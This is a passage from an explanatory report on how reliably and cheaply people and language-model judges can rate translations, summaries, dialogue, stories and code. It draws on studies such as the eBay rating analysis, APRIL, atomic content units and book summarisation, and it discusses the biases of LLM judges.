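Translation's established standards help little if judges don't apply them. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) analysed the 148,000 star ratings that had proved too noisy to train on. The ratings came from eBay shoppers who saw product titles translated from English into Spanish. Shoppers could hover over a title to read the original and rate the translation from one to five stars.

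Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05), and they hardly agreed with each other (kappa 0.12). Another three annotators had the simpler task of saying whether they agreed with a shopper's rating. They reached a kappa of 0.45, and a majority agreed with only 42% of the 2,000 ratings they checked.

The researchers couldn't tell what the shoppers had meant to rate. A low score might reflect the translation, the photograph, the product or a bad experience with a seller. Many titles are also strings of keywords, which makes fluency hard to judge. Shoppers gave the translation for a packet of bean seeds an average of 1 star, while the bilingual annotators gave it 4.66. The shoppers' low rating may well have been justified, because the translation leaves "Bean Bush" in English and moves "King" from the name of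 one variety to another.

A reward model could learn almost nothing from these star ratings. Its predictions correlated at only 0.12 with the actual ratings, compared with 0.88 when the same kind of model learned to predict an automatic score.

Shoppers' clicks were more useful. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers measured the share of the search words that appeared in the title. For example, one shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that contained "bicicleta" but used another word for lock, so the title scored 0.5. Training on 164,065 such records improved both the match with searches and a general translation score. The clicks helped because searchers had a clear purpose, but clicks mainly show whether a title uses the customer's words, which is a narrow part of translation quality.

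The eBay case suggests that the reliability of translation ratings depends on who gives them. It doesn't show that summaries are easier to rate, because shoppers might rate those just as unreliably.

### When summaries are easier to judge

Suppose someone posts this invented message on a forum:

My bike was stolen outside work last night. The security guard has a video, but he'll only give it to the police. Should I report the theft online or go to the station?

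One summary reads, "Bike stolen outside work, and the guard will only give the video to the police. Report it online or in person?" Another reads, "Bike stolen outside work, and the guard refuses to call the police." The second invents a refusal and leaves out the question. Any careful reader of English can see this without special training. The reader also doesn't have to guess what the summary is for, because the writer wants an answer to a question.

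At the speeds from OpenAI's book project, reading the post and comparing the summaries would take about 1.7 minutes and cost 71 cents. At the in-house evaluators' pace, comparing two Russian translations of the same post would take 4.9 minutes and cost $2.05, and the annotator has to know both languages. The translation figures are a little high because those evaluators marked errors as well as scoring. Choosing between summaries isn't always easy when the post is short. The two summaries of the young man's short post about his first date left out different facts that mattered.

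### Dialogue, long answers, stories and code

The conditions that make translation or summarisation harder to judge also help to compare them with other generation tasks. The properties that matter most are how much annotators have to read, whether they have a source for checking claims, whether they agree on what counts as an error, and what expertise they need.

For dialogue tasks, an annotator reads the conversation so far and two or more possible next replies. There is little to read at first, but the amount grows with every turn. In their 2020 overview of learning from users, Kreutzer and colleagues argue that noisy feedback is an even greater problem for dialogue than for translation, because a conversation can continue in so many acceptable ways, but they don't measure the difference.

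Dialogue projects can write their own standards. In their survey, Fernandes and colleagues describe how Glaese and colleagues listed rules for a system and asked people whether its replies broke them. This makes the judgement more like looking for errors in a translation. But the rules may not be enough to decide which of two acceptable replies is better, and Fernandes and colleagues also mention a trade-off between making replies helpful and making them harmless. Meta found with Llama 2 that dialogue also gets harder to judge as models improve.

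In **long-form question answering**, a system answers a question in several paragraphs, often without a source document. To check a claim, the annotator has to know the subject or look it up. If two answers about a tax rule contradict each other, for example, a lay reader may prefer the clearer one even if it is wrong. As with a summary, the annotator also has to decide how much detail the person asking wants. If the project supplies the documents behind an answer, checking it is more like checking a summary, because the annotator has to search a long text.

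**Stories.** A story has no source to be faithful to, apart from any instructions the writer received. The closest measurements come from the literary translation study, because its readers compared English prose. They reached 64% agreement on short passages but only 40% on whole excerpts. Readers may disagree even more about two different stories, which differ in plot and characters as well as wording. A narrow criterion, such as the cheerful style in one of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, probably makes stories easier to judge.

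A computer can check code by running it and comparing the result with the right answer, but an annotator can't check a summary this way. Kreutzer and colleagues give the extreme example of turning a question into a database query, where perhaps only one query returns the correct answer. Tests can therefore replace many human judgements about whether code works. But they don't show whether it is easy to read or maintain, and a program can pass incomplete tests and fail later. Programmers have to judge these things, and they may have to read much more than the few lines that changed.

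There is much less evidence for these four tasks than for translation and summarisation. The story row in the table relies on a study of translated novels, and the dialogue row relies mostly on arguments about the task. The rows for long answers and code describe how the work is done but include no measured times, costs or agreement to support a comparison.

| Task | What the annotator reads | Source for checking claims | Shared standard of error | Expertise |
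|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation** | One segment and its translations, sometimes with context | The matching segment | Detailed for meaning and grammar, weaker for style | Two languages |
| **Summarisation** | The whole source and short summaries | The whole source | Good for facts, weaker for importance | One language, plus the subject for specialised texts |
| **Dialogue** | The conversation and possible replies | Usually none | Each project's own rules | One language, plus the subject for factual replies |
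| **Long-form answers** | A question and long answers | Often none | Good for facts, weaker for the right amount of detail | Knowledge of the subject, or time to look it up |
| **Stories** | Each story in full | None | Little beyond grammar and consistency | Experience as a reader |
| **Code** | The task, the code and often the surrounding program | Tests, if they exist | Good for whether it works, weaker for readability | Programming |

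## What makes the data cheaper, and what is lost?

Projects can save money by asking annotators fewer or smaller questions, giving them less to read, or having language models do the judging. These methods, described below, remove part of the annotators' job, which for summaries is often deciding what matters in the source. Showing annotators several outputs after one reading of the source also saves time, but they still do the whole job.

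### Asking fewer questions

Active preference learning uses the answers so far to choose the next question, so that each answer tells the project more. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL*, applied it to sets of about ten news articles on one topic. Their system works in five steps:

1. A program builds thousands of 100-word candidate summaries by copying sentences from the articles.
2. It shows the user two candidates and asks which is better.
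3. It uses the answer to update its estimated scores for all the candidates.
4. It picks the next pair based on those scores and repeats the process.
5. After the last answer, it searches for the best summary it can build according to what it has learned.

The score for a candidate y has two parts:

score(y) = (1 − β) h(y) + β w·φ(y)

Here h is a built-in rule that rates how much of the articles a summary covers and how little it repeats itself. φ(y) is a list of 200 numbers describing the summary's word pairs, and w contains the weights the program learns from the user's choices. Ten answers are far too few to set 200 weights reliably, so the researchers set β to 0.3 for ten answers and 0.7 for 100. When the program learned from ten answers without the built-in rule, its ranking was no better than the rule's alone, however the ten pairs were chosen.

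The researchers first tested APRIL with simulated users. On topics from 2004, ten error-free answers raised the summaries' word overlap with reference summaries from 0.372 to 0.410. An older method, which used each answer once and then discarded it, reached only 0.392 after 100 answers. When the simulated users often confused summaries of similar quality, ten answers raised APRIL's overlap only to 0.388.

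In 2019, Gao and colleagues asked 12 people to choose between pairs of summaries. Each choice took 43 seconds on average, compared with 102 seconds to mark the important word pairs in a single summary. At that pace, ten choices take about seven minutes and cost about $3 at $25 an hour. The participants saved some of that time by reading two 200-word abstracts about the topic instead of the articles. The full system also keeps one summary on screen from each question to the next, so ten questions require reading 11 summaries instead of 20.

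People were much less reliable when two summaries were close in quality. The researchers scored each summary from 0 to 10 by its overlap with the references, and found that this curve fitted the answers well:

probability of choosing the better summary = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / 2.14))

| Gap between the two scores | Chance of choosing the better summary | Information in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.04 bits |
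| 3 | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 5 | 91% | 0.57 bits |
| 7 | 96% | 0.77 bits |

The 2019 system therefore shows a new summary that differs as much as possible from the previous one. In simulations, 50 questions chosen this way gave a better ranking of the candidates than 100 chosen at random. But data collected without close pairs provides little information about choosing between two good summaries.

"Better" in this table means only closer to the references. Some answers that count as mistakes may reflect what the reader wanted to know. For one set of articles, about John Lennon, the summaries built from users' answers overlapped less with the references than the summary built without those answers, yet four of seven people preferred the summaries built from answers.

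Across three topics, the seven people preferred the summary based on their own ten answers in 15 of 21 cases. That is encouraging for so little work, though the test was small. The improvement was also modest in simulations on the 2001 topics. Ten answers closed about a tenth of the gap between having no answers and training directly on the overlap score, and a hundred closed about a quarter.

The main limitation is that the answers apply to only one reader and one set of articles. APRIL can tailor a summary with ten answers, but another topic requires ten more. It doesn't produce a general set of preferences that can train a model to summarise any text.

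### Comparing systems on fewer articles

Shaib and colleagues first tested how few articles are enough to compare two systems with automatic scores, as a step towards their figure of 50. Two models, FlanT5 and StableLM, summarised about 10,000 articles from each of three news collections. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of each size they tested. Samples of only 25 to 50 articles were usually enough to identify the model that scored higher on the full collection.

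They repeated the test with human rankings of 100 articles per collection, adding GPT-4 as a third system. They report that samples of 50 articles always gave the same winner as the full 100, while samples of 25 occasionally didn't.

This is unlikely to hold for systems that are close in quality. In one collection, people preferred StableLM to FlanT5 54% of the time. If that is the true rate, a majority of 50 independent judgements would favour FlanT5 about a quarter of the time. If the true rate is 79%, as it was for GPT-4 against StableLM, a majority of 50 would almost never favour StableLM.

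*Revisiting the Gold Standard* is more cautious about small samples. It estimates how often an evaluation would detect a real difference between two summarisation systems. With 50 to 100 articles, an evaluation would do so 80% of the time only if the systems' word-overlap scores were more than 5 points apart. If the scores were 1 to 2 points apart, it would detect the difference about 20% of the time with 100 articles and about half the time with 500.

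Having one proofreader rank summaries of 500 articles instead of 50 would raise the cost from about $163 to $1,625. The smaller sample is a sensible start when one system may be clearly better. A reward model has to learn what makes one summary better than another across many texts, so the smaller sample saves little when training one.

### Asking smaller questions

Annotators can answer narrow questions about a summary more quickly and consistently than questions about its overall quality. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* uses narrow questions about atomic content units, short statements that each contain one fact from a reference summary. The researchers write the units, and crowd workers check which ones appear in each system's summary. A summary's score is the share of units the workers find in it.

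Suppose the closure summary is the reference for the local news item about the library. It contains five facts: the closing date, the length of the closure, the roof repairs, the temporary branch and its opening hours. The cost summary mentions only the roof repairs, so it scores 1 out of 5. If the cost summary were the reference, the closure summary would get the same low score. Annotators could agree perfectly on both scores, but neither score shows which summary is more useful.

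Writing the units took 2 to 5 minutes per reference and about 150 hours in all. At $25 an hour, that would cost $3,750, or about 17 cents for each of the 22,000 summaries. A project can reuse the units whenever it tests a new system on the same articles. Workers earned $0.15 to $0.55 per summary for the checking. At the target wage of $12 an hour, that implies 45 seconds to 2.75 minutes of work per summary.

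Workers agreed much more when asked the narrower question. Alpha was about 0.75 for the units, but only 0.22 when workers from the same pool rated from 1 to 5 how well summaries captured an article's key points. The two alphas come from different kinds of answer, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much the narrower question improved agreement.

The score ignores everything that isn't in the reference. A summary can add a false statement without losing points, and awkward writing costs nothing as long as the facts are there. Every unit also counts equally, so the closing date is worth as much as the branch's opening hours. Because longer summaries have more room for matching facts, the researchers also calculate an adjusted score:

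adjusted score = share of units found × e^(min(0, (1 − summary length / reference length) / α))

This α controls the length penalty and is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. It was 2 for the main news collection, so a summary 40% longer than the reference keeps about 82% of its score. A summary shorter than the reference receives no penalty.

One example is about a football match in which Arsenal's goalkeeper collided with a Chelsea player. BRIO, a model trained on news summaries, included 77% of the units, while GPT-3 included 33%. GPT-3 used part of its summary for television pundits' view that the collision deserved a penalty, which the reference doesn't mention. Workers who saw the article rated GPT-3's summary 4.0 out of 5 and BRIO's 3.3.

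### Judging a book in pieces

For summaries of whole novels, Wu and colleagues reduced the amount of text people had to read before each judgement. They estimate that collecting data from people who had read the entire book would cost more than 50 times as much per data point.

Their program cuts a book into passages, and a model summarises each one. The program then joins these summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and the same model summarises each joined text. This repeats until one summary is left. A 100,000-word novel would have about 220 passages, whose summaries would be joined into roughly 20 sections, then two, then one.

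An annotator can compare two summaries at any level after reading only the text they summarise. At the lowest level this is a passage from the book, and higher up it is a set of earlier summaries. The team began with passages from the start of each book, because bad summaries of these would have wasted annotators' time at higher levels. After training only on the first section and its passages, the model could already summarise the rest.

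Annotators at the higher levels can't see what earlier summaries left out. Suppose each of four rounds of summarising keeps an important event 90% of the time. The event then reaches the final summary only 66% of the time, although every round looks fairly good to its annotators. Annotators who haven't read the ending may also be unable to tell what is important. In a detective novel, a remark in chapter two that the gardener is left-handed may look trivial to them.

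The finished summaries contained important events but often left out important details or missed the broader context. They matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5% of books. The method made it possible to train the model, but the researchers still needed people who had read whole books to judge the summaries.

Summarising in pieces does make claims easier to check. A reader who doubts a claim in the final summary can trace it through the earlier summaries to the original passage. An annotator with only the final summary would have to search a 400-page novel for that passage.

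### Reading a reference instead of the source

Annotators can also skip the source and compare each summary with a reference summary. At the reading speed in OpenAI's book project, a 1,200-token article takes five minutes to read, while a typical 55-word news reference takes about 20 seconds.

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* tested how this affects the results. Workers rated 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles on a scale from 1 to 5. In one condition they saw the article, in another they saw only the reference summary, and in a third they saw neither and rated how good each summary seemed.

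Across the 12 systems, ratings made with the article had a correlation of −0.25 with ratings made with the reference, so the two would rank the systems quite differently. In a separate comparison of four models, GPT-3 came first when workers had the article and last when they had the reference. Workers with the article rated the references below all four models. A project that saves time by using such references may therefore reward models for imitating summaries that people don't much like.

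The choice also changes which automatic metrics appear to work. The table shows how closely four of them matched the workers' rankings of the systems, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

| Metric | What it compares | Match with ratings based on the article | Match with ratings based on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Words shared with the reference | −0.21 | 0.84 |
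| BERTScore | Similarity of words in meaning | −0.18 | 0.78 |
| QAEval | Answers to questions about the reference | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| Lite³Pyramid | Facts shared with the reference | 0.67 | −0.17 |

A researcher who used the first set of ratings would choose Lite³Pyramid, and one who used the second would choose ROUGE-1. Summary length probably explains part of the reversal. Ratings based on the article strongly favoured systems that wrote longer summaries (a correlation of 0.88), while ratings based on the reference tended to favour shorter ones.

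But having the article may not have helped the workers much. Their ratings with the article correlated at 0.93 with those of workers who saw only the summaries. In a follow-up with four workers, a worker's rating without the article also predicted their rating with it better than other workers' ratings did. Some may have hardly used the article, since the pay implies only 5 to 15 minutes per task. A project that pays workers to read articles needs to check that the reading affects their answers.

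WMT made the same saving when its crowd workers compared Chinese-to-English translations with an English reference. The saving is larger for summaries because the annotator skips a whole article, whereas a translation annotator skips only one sentence.

### Letting a model judge

An LLM judge is a language model that receives the source, the outputs and a set of instructions, then returns a choice or a score. It cuts the cost of annotators' time to almost nothing. Suppose a model costs a hypothetical $5 per million tokens. Comparing two summaries of a book passage might use 2,000 tokens and cost one cent, compared with $1.67 for an annotator paid $25 an hour. The 64,832 comparisons in OpenAI's 2020 dataset would cost about $650 instead of $108,000. Judging every pair twice, with the order of the summaries reversed the second time, would double the LLM judge's cost to about $1,300.

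The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Shaib and colleagues checked how often automatic methods picked the same winner as people did in 36 comparisons, which covered three pairs of systems, three news collections and four questions about the summaries. GPT-4, given the same instructions as the proofreaders, picked the human winner in 78% of them, as did simple word overlap. G-Eval, which has a language model score each summary, picked it in 44%. Shaib and colleagues write that all the methods were better than chance, but G-Eval's result is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

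*Revisiting the Gold Standard* used a GPT-4 version of G-Eval to estimate how much of a reference each summary contained. G-Eval ranked the news systems about as well as word overlap did, but was much worse on individual summaries, where its correlation with human scores was 0.27, against 0.47 for word overlap. Each method put only six of the 11 closest pairs of systems in the same order as the human scores. These weaknesses matter for a reward model, which has to judge individual outputs and small differences.

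Both studies used early versions of GPT-4, so they are weak evidence of how accurate current models are, but newer studies still found problems. Haldar and Hockenmaier reported in 2025 that language models often gave inconsistent ratings when they judged the same text repeatedly. Averaging several answers can reduce this problem and is affordable at a cent each. In the hotel study from the same year, some models marked far too many errors and others far too few, which averaging more of the same model's answers wouldn't correct.

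Developers can also train a reward model on an LLM judge's choices, called AI feedback, instead of human ones. The training formula stays the same. MT-Pref similarly used a scoring program for translation, and needed new human ratings only to choose that program.

In another approach, a model marks possible errors and people check them. Checking can be easier than judging from scratch. In the eBay study, annotators agreed much more when they only had to accept or reject an existing rating. But people may concentrate on what the model has marked. If it marks nothing in the smooth translation of the clinic's notice, a hurried annotator may overlook the missing school holidays.

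### Do models still need human judgements?

Developers who use models as judges can argue that people are an imperfect standard too. OpenAI's trained annotators agreed with each other on only 72% of pairs, and professional translators missed more than half of the errors that other professionals marked. A model's judgment that costs a cent can be useful even if it is no better than theirs. Crowd workers may also use a language model to answer, so a project may pay human rates for model-generated judgments.

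The main objection to using an LLM judge is that its mistakes can be systematic. Suppose human annotators choose wrongly on 17% of pairs at random. A reward model trained on enough of their choices can still learn what they generally prefer, because the mistakes don't consistently favour one kind of summary. Now suppose an LLM judge is wrong on only 10% of pairs, but these are all cases where the shorter summary is better. The reward model will learn to prefer the longer summary in such cases, and more labels from the same judge will reinforce this.

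Human judgements can share biases too. Workers in one study liked GPT-3's summaries best even without seeing the articles. *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, which reports the study, warns that models trained on human feedback may learn such general preferences instead of the task. An LLM judge trained on similar feedback could have the same preferences. It may also favour its own writing or that of related models, which matters if the same company builds both the judge and the model it judges.

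A project therefore needs some human judgements to find out where its judge goes wrong, but far fewer than it would need to train a reward model from scratch. If two people judge the same 400 pairs, the project can compare how often the model agrees with each person with how often the two people agree with each other. At 72% agreement, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The 800 judgements would cost around $1,300 at $1.67 each. They would be enough to detect a large overall problem, but the project would need more pairs to study a specific weakness, such as a bias against short summaries.

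The judge also needs to be checked again when the purpose of the summaries changes. In the study by Shaib and colleagues, people slightly preferred StableLM to FlanT5 overall, but slightly preferred FlanT5 when they imagined monitoring the news for important world events. A judge that predicts the first preference correctly could be wrong about the second, and only people who want the summaries for that purpose can settle whether it is.

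Models can plausibly do most of the judging now for clear errors in common languages or short, familiar texts. The case for using them is weaker for judging what a particular group of readers wants. Translation also has an advantage in testing model judges, because researchers can compare them with WMT's latest human judgements. A team that wants to validate a model judge for summaries of contracts or medical consultations will usually have to collect the human judgements itself.
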